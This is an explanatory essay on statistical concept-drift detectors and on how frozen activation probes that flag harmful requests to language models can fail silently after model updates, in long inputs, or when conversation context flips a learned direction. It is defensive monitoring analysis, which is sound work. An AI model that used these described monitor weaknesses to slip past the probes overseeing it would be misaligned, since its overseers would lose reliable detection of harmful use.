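# Concept drift detection as a precedent for monitoring the internals of AI models

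## What drift is, and what a monitor has to notice

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that a model's data come from. A company fits a model to past examples and deploys it, and the world then changes while the model stays the same. Concept drift detection uses statistics to notice such changes, preferably before the model makes many mistakes. It grew out of factory quality control, and engineers now use it on fraud screening, spam filters, industrial sensors and patient monitors. It could also be used on newer monitors that read a concept from inside a large language model, since engineers also fit these monitors once and then leave them in place.

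We use two examples throughout. The first is a fraud classifier at a payments company, which takes the features of a transaction (amount, merchant, hour, device) and scores how likely it is to be fraudulent. Payment behavior changes over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes honest buyers adopting mobile wallets while fraudsters devise new strategies. The second example is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a request to predict whether the request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed such probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

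### Which part of the data changes

Write X for the input and Y for the *label*, the true answer for that input, as opposed to the model's prediction. For the fraud classifier, X is the list of transaction features and Y is "fraud" or "not fraud". P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how often each answer is right for an input of that kind. The two multiply to give the joint distribution:

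P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as any difference between the joint distributions P(X, Y) at two points in time. Since P(X, Y) is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), the difference must come from a change in P(X), called *virtual drift*, a change in P(Y|X), called *real drift*, or both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that wallet payments make up 5% of transactions and 0.4% of them are fraudulent, against 0.2% of ordinary card payments. If wallets grow to 40% of traffic and both fraud rates hold, the drift is virtual only. Overall fraud still rises, from 0.21% to 0.28%, because more of the traffic is of the riskier kind. If wallets instead stay at 5% but thieves find a way to hijack them that raises their fraud rate to 2%, the drift is real, even though the mix of payments has not changed. Gama and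 colleagues give the example of a reader of property news who buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep coming, but the relevant ones are now about holiday homes.

The surveys slightly understate the risk of virtual drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that virtual drift leaves the decision boundary, the line between the two answers, where it was. That is true of the ideal boundary, but a fitted model only approximates it, and does so worst where it had few training examples. This is why Khan and Sadaoui warn of accuracy problems on under-represented inputs. A classifier that handles wallet payments poorly does little damage while they are 5% of traffic, but if they grow to 40%, the same weakness may account for most of its errors.

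Two more terms describe cases in which one part of the distribution stays fixed. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, so it is virtual drift without real drift. Under *label shift*, the overall frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, P(X|Y), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. A clinic keeps using it through a winter surge, when more people have pneumonia but the disease causes the same symptoms.

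The probability of disease given a symptom still changes. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.9%. When 5% have it, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. Label shift therefore normally brings real drift. It also changes the inputs, since the share of patients who cough rises from 10.1% to 14%. Label shift occurs in fraud detection too, where *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) counts a shift in the balance between good customers and fraudsters as one form of drift.

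Terms for the types of drift vary across the literature. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible uses of "virtual drift"; here it means any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Khan and Sadaoui at one point give holiday spending as an example of real drift and new fraud tactics as one of virtual drift. This reverses their own definitions, since holiday shopping mainly changes which purchases occur, while a new tactic changes which purchases are fraudulent.

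### How a change unfolds

Drift takes several forms, two of which Gama and colleagues illustrate with a sensor in a chemical plant. If a technician replaces the sensor with one that is calibrated differently, the readings jump, and the drift is *abrupt*. If the sensor slowly wears out, the readings pass through many intermediate states, and the drift is *incremental*. In *gradual* drift, the old and new distributions alternate, with the new one becoming more frequent, as when a reader whose interest has shifted from housing news to holidays keeps going back to housing news for a while. In *recurring* drift, an earlier distribution returns, as when an old fashion comes back or card spending returns to its holiday pattern. A single freak reading is an outlier and doesn't require a change to the model.

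*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives a criterion that covers every pattern of drift: a stream drifts exactly when the data and their time of arrival are statistically dependent. In other words, there is drift if knowing when the data arrived helps at all in guessing what they look like. Nearly every live stream drifts by that standard, so a useful monitor has to pick out the changes that matter.

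Most drift detectors compare a *reference window*, older data that the owner treats as normal, with a *current window* of recent data. If the data is labelled, the owner can compare error rates. If it isn't, one option is a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing that matters has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. Making a given detector more sensitive shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

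This trade-off is older than machine learning. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart, which plots a measurement from a production process between two limits, typically three standard deviations either side of the average. When the process is stable and its measurements are normally distributed, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits. The chart detects large shifts quickly but small ones slowly, because it treats each point separately. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. Page rated such schemes by their average run length, the expected number of items sampled before someone acts. A long average run length means few false alarms when the process is working properly, but slow detection when it is faulty.

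Machine learning researchers took up the problem in the 1980s. Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986) framed it as telling noise from drift. When a learned rule gives a wrong prediction, the learner must decide whether the example was a fluke or the concept has begun to change. Their program, STAGGER, tracked changing logical rules from noisy examples. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs of 1996 learned from a sliding window of recent examples and discarded the rest. From 1998 on, as Gama and colleagues recount, researchers also applied control charts from manufacturing to learning systems, treating a classifier's performance as the process to keep under control.

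### Reading a concept from activations

*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long. Call one such list the vector a. A linear probe multiplies each number in it by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

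score = w·a + b

The probe flags a request if its score reaches a threshold T. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), the constant b = −1 and the activations a = (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) give a score of 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.5. If T = 0.4, the probe flags this request.

To find w and b, engineers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer and fit a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. Probes differ in which tokens they use. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, while the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages the score over all tokens. The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used it to study what the layers of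 a network do. Probes are a cheap way to monitor a model because the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the sum above. Having a second language model of comparable ability read every exchange could double the cost of the service.

A probe depends on a *concept mapping*, the assumed link between a pattern in the activations and a meaning people give it. Here the assumption is that a high score along w means harm. The training data support that link only for prompts like those in the training set, and only for the model as it was when the probe was trained. A probe is *frozen* if w and b stay fixed after training.

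Probes are often judged by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive case, here a harmful prompt, scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four benign prompts score 0.7, 0.2, 0.15 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in ten of the twelve harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

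The *operating point* is the probe's false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts it flags) and true-positive rate (the share of harmful prompts it flags) at the threshold T in use. At T = 0.5, the seven prompts give a false-positive rate of 1 in 4 and a true-positive rate of 2 in 3. If every score rises by 0.4, all twelve comparisons come out as before and the AUROC is still 0.83, but the probe now flags three of the four benign prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies the usual arrangement, in which the deployer sets T once so that 1% of benign prompts reach it. With 1,000 stored benign prompts, that puts T at the tenth-highest score.

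### What can move under a frozen probe

The activations depend on the request x, on the earlier conversation c and on the model's own weights θ. Written out in full, the probe computes

score = w·a(x, c, θ) + b

and its owner holds only w, b and T fixed.

A model's inputs change as its users' behaviour changes. For example, people increasingly paste in long documents, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to long ones. The shift to longer inputs is a change in P(X), much like the change when card customers switch to digital wallets.

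Context can change within a single session. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a couple of example exchanges with reversed answers. On held-out science questions, false answers then scored as more "factual" than true ones, even though the model's weights and the scientific facts were unchanged.

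The model's weights change when the deployer compresses it, fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples) or takes a new release from the developer. Even if users send the same prompts and the same ones are harmful, each prompt now produces different activations. Whether this counts as real drift depends on how the input, X, is defined. If X is the text, P(Y|X) has not changed. If X is the activation vector, which is all the probe receives, P(Y|X) may well have changed, because a pattern that used to accompany harmful requests can now accompany harmless ones. Hinder and colleagues trace drift to the observed process, its environment or the sensors. For a probe, the language model is the sensor, so an update is like replacing the instrument in the chemical plant, except that it recalibrates thousands of readings at once.

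### Silent failure

A *silent failure* is a loss of accuracy that the monitored quantities do not show. Suppose the fraud classifier handles 100,000 transactions a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and flags 1,000, including 150 of the fraudulent ones. Fraudsters then learn to make their purchases resemble ordinary ones, and the classifier catches only 60 of the 200. Its detection rate has fallen from 75% to 30%, but the daily count of flags has fallen only from 1,000 to 910, which normal daily variation could explain. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) states the general rule that, until labels arrive, a change in P(Y|X) is detectable only if P(X) changes with it.

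Fraud labels arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for labels at 30 to 180 days. The figures probably differ because they cover different kinds of label. The 2021 research agenda notes that customer escalations often come much later than investigators' findings. The delay matters because people in this field mostly diagnose drift from a rise in the error rate, as *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes.

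When the harmful-request probe misses a dangerous request, there may be no later report that reveals the error, as a chargeback does for fraud. Shire and Kim describe a deployer who, after an update, still believes that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. If the true rate has at least doubled, the probe *fails closed* and blocks people it used to let through. If the rate has dropped to half or less, it *fails open*. Failing open is likely to be harder to notice, because blocked users may complain. A check on AUROC can miss both failures, as in the seven-prompt example above.

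A probe for factual statements can fail in a way that is even harder to notice. Suppose half the statements it scores are true, and it gives true statements +1 and false ones −1. If a conversation swaps those scores, their distribution stays the same but every verdict is wrong. The owner cannot detect this from unlabelled scores, however many they collect. One remedy is a *canary set*, which consists of stored examples with known labels that the owner rescores from time to time to check that the monitor still works. This helps only if those examples pass through the same weights as the live ones and come after the same kind of conversation.

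## Watching the error rate when labels arrive

The most direct way to notice that a model has gone wrong is to count its mistakes. Each time a label arrives, the owner compares it with the model's prediction and records a 1 for an error or a 0 for a correct answer. Detecting drift then means deciding when errors have become too frequent to be due to chance. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, point out that such a detector doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it can work with any classifier, including a decision tree or a neural network.

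In the worked examples below, a classifier gets 10% of cases wrong until something changes, and 20% wrong afterwards.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM keeps a single running total, g, which starts at zero. The survey by Gama et al. (2013) gives its update rule (with δ where this version has k):

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when g(t) > λ

Here x(t) is how far the latest observation lies above its normal level, k is an allowance for excesses too small to matter, and λ is the alarm threshold. For a classifier, x(t) is the latest 1 or 0 minus the usual error rate. The total cannot drop below zero, so a long run of correct answers can't leave a negative total that would delay a later alarm. After an alarm, the total resets to zero.

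With a usual error rate of 10%, k = 0.045 and a threshold of λ = 11.5, each error adds 1 − 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.855 to the total, and each correct answer subtracts 0.145. While the error rate stays at 10%, the total loses 0.045 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. At an error rate of 20%, it gains 0.055 per case on average, so it reaches the threshold after about 210 cases. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm comes only by chance. A smaller k would catch that change, but with more false alarms.

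The threshold λ controls how often false alarms occur. In the theoretical version of CUSUM, each case adds the logarithm of a ratio, the observation's likelihood at the bad error rate divided by its likelihood at the normal rate. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a bound for this version. If the threshold on the logarithmic scale is h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h cases. With ones and zeros, this is the same rule as above in different units, and λ = 11.5 corresponds to an h of about 9.3, or an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms. Raising λ to 14.4 increases that to at least 100,000, while the detection delay grows only from about 210 cases to 260. Small changes take many more cases to detect. A CUSUM tuned to catch a rise from 10% to 12%, with false alarms 10,000 cases apart, needs about 4,400.

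Designers usually fix the false-alarm rate first and then look for the shortest delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore minimized the worst-case delay, and proved in 1971 that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as the allowed false-alarm rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that the owner knows the error rates before and after the change, but in practice people know the first roughly and can only guess the second.

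The *Page-Hinkley* test is a variant for owners who don't have a trusted baseline. It measures each observation against the average of all observations so far:

m(T) = sum of (x(t) − average so far − k) over all cases up to T, with an alarm when m(T) − (lowest m so far) > λ

Here x(t) is the 1 or 0. Subtracting the lowest value has the same effect as CUSUM's floor at zero. The baseline now moves with the data, which is a weakness when errors increase gradually. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20%, starting with the first case. The running average ends at 15%, so the current error rate is never more than 5 percentage points above it. With k = 0.045, the sum starts to rise only in the last tenth of the climb.

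### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004, when Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, applied the logic of a control chart to a classifier that keeps learning. On stable data, such a classifier's error rate should fall or level off as it receives more examples, so a significant rise suggests that the data have changed. DDM works as follows:

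1. After each labelled case i, compute the error rate p over all cases so far and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. If p + s is the lowest value yet, store that p and s as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, issue a warning and start storing cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, declare drift, fit a new model to the cases stored since the warning, and start again.

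If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and leaves the model alone.

Suppose the best error rate so far is 10%, reached after 1,000 cases. Then s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95%. The warning line is 10% + 2 × 0.95%, or about 11.9%, and the drift line is about 12.8%. DDM compares p + s with these lines, not p alone, so it warns when the error rate reaches about 11% and declares drift at about 11.9%.

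If the error rate jumps to 20% after case 1,000, the average rises slowly because the older cases still count. DDM gives a warning after about 105 more cases and a drift alarm after about 240. If the jump came after 10,000 stable cases, the alarm would take about 640. DDM averages over what Lu and colleagues call a landmark window, whose start stays fixed while its end moves forward.

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets with 1,000 examples per concept. In one of them, points below a sine curve switch from positive to negative. A neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without the detector and 1.9% with it. The error rate of a perceptron, the simplest of their three learners, fell only from 12.6% to 11.5%, and on another data set the perceptron did slightly worse with DDM than without. They also predicted electricity price movements in New South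 Wales. For the last day of the data, a decision tree trained on the cases that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4%, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all earlier data. The best training period they could find by using the test answers also gave 10.4%. DDM raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. In six of the eight artificial data sets, the change reverses every label at once, which is about as visible as drift can be. Every label also arrived immediately after the prediction. The paper gives confidence levels of 95% and 99% for the two lines, but those levels apply to a single check, and DDM checks after every case.

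The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), one of two relatives of DDM in common use, tracks the number of cases between one error and the next, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. Lu and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the distance between correct classifications. According to *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-multiflow, EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance and divides the sum by its highest value so far. A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning, and one below 0.90 signals drift. If errors occur independently, a rise in the error rate from 10% to just over 11% is enough to bring the ratio down to 0.90. The cutoffs are the same however many errors the average is based on, so early in a stream EDDM can raise an alarm based on only a handful.

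Ross and colleagues use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a recent error rate in which older cases gradually lose influence:

Z(t) = 0.8 × Z(t−1) + 0.2 × (latest 1 or 0)

Ross and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when Z exceeds the long-run error rate by L standard deviations. They wanted to control the rate of false alarms, which other detectors left unknown. If a detector reports five changes in 500 cases, and it produces a false alarm every 100 cases, all five may be false. Ross and colleagues used simulation to find the L that gives a chosen average gap between false alarms, and published formulas for it. At an error rate of 10%, the formulas give L = 2.15 for a false alarm every 100 cases and 3.36 for one every 400, but only 1.91 for one every 1,000. Making false alarms rarer requires a higher L, so the last value looks wrong, and anyone building this detector should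 recalculate the limits by simulation.

### ADWIN

Some detectors compare recent cases with older ones and leave the user to decide how many cases count as recent. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removed that choice. Their detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of results that grows while nothing changes. At each step it considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the two average error rates differ by more than a bound ε, it drops the older part. The bound is

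ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

and δ is a confidence setting chosen by the user.

With δ = 0.05 and two halves of 500 cases, m is 250 and ln(4 × 1,000/0.05) is 11.3, so ε = √(11.3/500) = 0.15. The error rates of the two halves must differ by 15 percentage points before ADWIN cuts. With halves of 2,000, the gap must be about 8 points. The survey by Gama et al. prints m with an extra factor of 2, which lowers the first threshold to 10.6 points and weakens the guarantee behind it.

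The fifteen-point gap that ADWIN requires is large. A plain comparison of two halves of 500 at an error rate of 10%, with the alarm at three standard errors, would need a gap of only 5.7 points, but it is valid only for one split that the analyst chose in advance and examined once. ADWIN's bound covers every split of the window, which is why n appears inside the logarithm, and it holds for any independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. If the error rate has not changed, the chance that ADWIN cuts at a given step is provably at most δ. False cuts at 5% of steps would be far too many, but the bound is so cautious that they are much rarer than that. Software versions usually use a tighter bound based on the variance in the window, so they react sooner.

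The table below shows how many cases each detector needs to detect the change after the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, if errors arrive at exactly their average rate. CUSUM and ADWIN use the settings above.

| Stable cases before the jump | CUSUM | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210 | 240 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 210 | 640 | 730 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 1,900 | 800 |

CUSUM does best partly because the user gives it the normal error rate and roughly how big a rise to expect. DDM takes longer to detect a change as old results build up in its average. A longer history helps ADWIN at first because it gives a firmer estimate of the old error rate. The three detectors have different false-alarm rates, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does suggest restarting DDM from time to time and using ADWIN for streams with plenty of data and no agreed baseline. ADWIN also detects falls in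 the error rate, and after it drops old results, the average of the rest is an up-to-date estimate of the model's error rate.

### What the average catches and what it hides

An error-rate monitor detects any large enough rise in the error rate, whether it comes from a new kind of fraud, more traffic of a kind the classifier handles badly, or a broken data feed that fills a column with zeros. Nobody has to anticipate the cause, which is an advantage over monitors that watch particular inputs.

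The alarm does not identify the cause either, and sometimes it goes off when the classifier is no worse than before. The fraud classifier from the opening example normally missed 50 frauds and wrongly flagged 850 honest transactions out of 100,000 a day, an error rate of 0.9%. If fraud rises tenfold to 2% of traffic, and the classifier's error rates on fraud and on honest transactions stay the same, its overall error rate rises to 1.3%, because more of the traffic is now fraud, which it gets wrong at a higher rate.

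Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose watching recall and specificity instead of the error rate. *Recall* is another name for the true-positive rate, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that the model correctly classifies as negative. Neither changes under pure label shift, when only the frequency of the classes changes. On synthetic streams and four real data sets, their detector raised no excess false alarms under this kind of shift, while error-rate detectors did. A fraud team would still want to know that fraud had risen tenfold, but retraining the classifier would be the wrong response.

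Tracking recall also exposes failures that barely change overall accuracy. In the earlier example of silent failure, disguised purchases cut recall from 75% to 30%, but errors rise only from 900 a day to 990, so accuracy falls from 99.1% to 99.01%. Even if every label arrived immediately, DDM with one day of traffic as its baseline would take about a week to reach its drift line, while a team that tracked recall would see the drop on the first day.

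Recall can be undefined when positives are rare. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about one in seven windows of 1,000 transactions contains no fraud, so recall is zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria warn that common software replaces this with 0 or 1, which produces sudden jumps on a dashboard that are unrelated to the model. They report no value in that case. Their detector also keeps a separate memory for each class, so that legitimate transactions do not push the last few frauds out of the record.

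A failure can also be confined to one region of the inputs. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, classify drift by how many classes it affects and by whether a class changes entirely or only in part. They warn that partial changes can be very subtle and still ruin predictions in one region. Suppose wallet payments are 5% of traffic, and their error rate rises from 10% to 30%. The overall error rate then rises from 10% to 11%. This is below DDM's warning threshold of 11.9% and its alarm threshold of 12.8%, so DDM would issue neither, except by chance. ADWIN would eventually detect the change, but it would need about 170,000 cases on each side of it. The obvious remedy is to run a separate detector for each important segment, but this produces more false alarms overall.

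Some changes leave the error rate unchanged. Ross and colleagues set these cases aside as very rare, and as unimportant because classification performance does not suffer. That is reasonable if all errors are equally serious, but in fraud detection they aren't. If the classifier catches 90 fewer frauds a day and also wrongly flags 90 fewer honest customers, it still makes 900 errors a day. A detector that monitors only the total can't detect the change, even though the company is losing far more money to fraud. The harmful-request probe has the same problem, since a missed request for help with a cyberattack matters more than an unnecessary refusal.

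### Late and missing labels

Everything so far assumes that the right answer arrives promptly. Ross and colleagues note that research on data streams usually makes this assumption. But Gama et al. observe that, at least in tasks like sorting email, nobody would need automated predictions if the right answers were easy to get.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels and labels with infinite latency, which never arrive. Gama et al. give the true fuel flow in an industrial boiler as an example of the last kind. Nobody can measure it, so engineers estimate it afterwards from the records.

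A constant delay in labels adds directly to the detection delay. If labels take seven days and the detector needs 240 labelled cases from after the change, the alarm comes seven days and 240 cases after the change. At 100,000 transactions a day, 240 cases is less than four minutes of traffic. The gap between CUSUM and ADWIN in the first row of the table, about 1,400 cases, is about 20 minutes. For a busy fraud system, getting labels a day sooner shortens detection far more than choosing a better detector.

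Where cases are scarce, waiting for labels and collecting enough cases both add substantially to the delay. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) studies models that predict which program changes will introduce defects. It cites findings that defects take from one day to more than eleven years to surface, with medians usually near or below 90 days. In its own data, 100 changes span about 90 days or more. A detector that needs 240 cases would therefore take at least seven months to collect them, on top of a 90-day wait for the labels.

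A long delay can also mean that labels are out of date when they arrive. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time a new concept takes to replace the old one. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new concept has taken over. At 1, they reflect a mixture of the two, and at 2, the concept that produced them is gone. If fraudsters switch tactics over three days and labels take seven days to arrive, the ratio is 2.3, and an owner who retrains on the newest labels is preparing the model for the previous tactic.

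Late labels do no more than delay the alarm if the wait for a label doesn't depend on the right answer or the model's prediction, because the labels already in hand are then a fair sample of slightly older traffic. Usually the wait does depend on them, because customers report missed frauds later than investigators confirm flagged ones. Suppose the model catches 150 of 200 frauds. Investigators confirm all 150 on the same day, but customers report only 30% of the 50 missed ones within a day. The team then knows of 165 frauds and calculates a recall of 91%, when the true recall is 75%. After the fraudsters change tactics, the model catches only 60 of 200 frauds, and customers still report 30% of the missed ones within a day. The team then knows of 102 frauds and calculates a recall of 59%, when the true recall is 30%.

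Both estimates make the classifier look better than it is, but the team can still see the fall if it compares day-old labels with earlier labels that were also a day old when it counted them. Yesterday's 59% isn't comparable with a mature figure from last quarter, because the two would differ even if nothing had changed. Comparing labels of the same age fails if customers start reporting fraud faster or more slowly.

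Another common shortcut is to assign a negative label when nothing has been reported. The software-defect study counts a change as clean if nobody has found a defect within the waiting period. If the median discovery time is 90 days, a 90-day wait labels half of all defective changes as clean. For those changes, a model's correct predictions are scored as errors and its misses as correct.

Sometimes the model's own decisions determine which labels exist. Prati and de Faria mention credit, where a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. A model that begins to reject good applicants can appear to keep improving on the loans that remain.

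Prati and de Faria offer a partial correction. While a label is missing, they count the case using the model's own probabilities, so a transaction with a 30% fraud score counts as 0.3 of a fraud. When the label arrives, it replaces the estimate. In their experiments, this recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision (the share of flags that are right) and specificity. The error in the estimate depends on how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, and real drift breaks that match. If disguised frauds get a score of 1%, then 100 of them count as a single fraud until customers report them. The correction is useful for filling gaps in a stable period, but it would be unwise to rely on it to detect a new kind of attack.

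### How many labels a random audit needs

A company can avoid the selection problem by labelling a random sample of all traffic, flagged or not, but this is expensive. For example, if positives are 1% of traffic, the company would need many labels to tell whether recall has fallen from 90% to 70%.

Only the positives in the sample provide information about recall. The formula for s in DDM gives a first estimate of the standard deviation of the measured recall. With 25 positives and a recall of 90%, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/25) = 0.06, so a recall of 70% is a little over three standard deviations below normal. If 1% of cases are positive, the owner must label about 2,500 random cases to find 25 positives. At a minute per case, this takes one person a working week.

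A drop of three standard deviations can still be missed, because the observed recall will vary around 70% too, so the alarm rule matters. If the owner raises an alarm at six or more misses among the 25 positives, the exact binomial probability of a false alarm is 3% at 90% recall, and the probability of detection is 81% at 70% recall. With 50 positives, which requires about 5,000 labels, and an alarm at 11 or more misses, these improve to about 1% and 92%. The number of positives in 2,500 random cases will vary, mostly between 15 and 35, so it is better to keep labelling until 25 are found.

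Detecting a fall takes far more labels when the fall is smaller or positives are rarer. The table gives the approximate number of randomly sampled labels needed for an 80% chance of detection with a false-alarm risk of about 3%.

| Positives in traffic | Recall falls from 90% to 70% | Recall falls from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 31,500 |
| 0.2% | 12,500 | 157,500 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 3,150,000 |

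These figures apply only if the owner already knows that normal recall is 90%. If the owner must also measure normal recall with an audit, each of the two audits needs about 60 positives to detect the larger fall. If positives make up 1% of traffic, that is about 12,000 labels in total.

Labelling every flagged case first does little to reduce the labelling work, because the change is in the number of missed positives, which rises from 1 in 1,000 cases to 3 in 1,000, all in the unflagged traffic. Someone has to read a great many harmless cases to find them. Some methods reduce labelling by asking for labels only after unlabelled data triggers an alarm, which helps only if the change shows up in that data.

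An owner who labels a few random cases every day can feed the positives into a CUSUM as they arrive instead of waiting for a full batch. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30%, with false alarms at least 1,000 positives apart on average, needs about 45 positives after the change to raise an alarm. If positives make up 1% of traffic and the owner labels 250 cases a day, that takes about 18 days. If one request in 10,000 to a language model is harmful, 250 labels a day yield one positive every 40 days on average, and the alarm takes nearly five years.

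## Comparing unlabelled data with two-sample tests

Labels can take years to accumulate when positives are rare, but a two-sample test needs only unlabelled inputs, which arrive continuously. The test measures the distance between the reference window and the current window, then calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution. An owner who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% (the 5% *significance level*) gets a false alarm in about one comparison in twenty when nothing has changed. A two-sample test cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the distribution of the compared data unchanged.

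### Testing one feature at a time

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* compares two samples of a single number, such as the transaction amount:

1. For every amount v, compute F_ref(v), the share of reference transactions at or below v, and F_cur(v), the same share for the current window.
2. Find the largest gap between them, D = max |F_ref(v) − F_cur(v)|.
3. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold that depends on the sample sizes.

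With n cases in each window, the threshold for D at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is about 0.061 when n is 1,000 and about 0.006 when n is 100,000. If 60% of last month's transactions were for $50 or less, 54% of today's are, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, then D is 0.06. This is just below the threshold with 1,000 transactions in each window, but ten times the threshold with 100,000.

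A fraud classifier has many features, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 features needs a p-value below 0.25% to raise an alarm. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the features are independent. The KS threshold rises slowly with the number of features. With 1,000 cases in each window, the required gap is 0.061 for one feature, 0.082 for 20 and 0.109 for 4,000.

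The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × (its rank)/K, and flags its feature and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of flagged features that are false alarms. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) used it on 20 synthetic features, five of which drifted. The KS test found all five once the drift was large enough, and flagged nothing when there was no drift.

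### Significant differences and important ones

A company that compares 100,000 transactions a day with 100,000 older ones will get an alarm if the share of transactions under $50 falls from 60% to 59%. Chance rarely produces such a change, but the change may have no effect on the classifier. Since traffic varies a little from day to day, the company could get an alarm every day.

Two-sample tests in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades. The two sets are supposed to be random samples from the same source. The difference was mostly in the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected significance level of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A check against the true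 labels suggested that the difference did not harm the classifier's performance.

The KS test can also miss a change that matters. If a fraud classifier flags 1% of transactions and that share doubles to 2%, the company has twice as many customers to call, but the largest gap between the two score distributions may be only 0.01. The KS test needs about 37,000 cases in each window for a gap that small to be statistically significant, while a direct comparison of the two flag rates needs about 1,100. Anyone who acts on a score threshold should therefore test the flag rate as well as the whole distribution.

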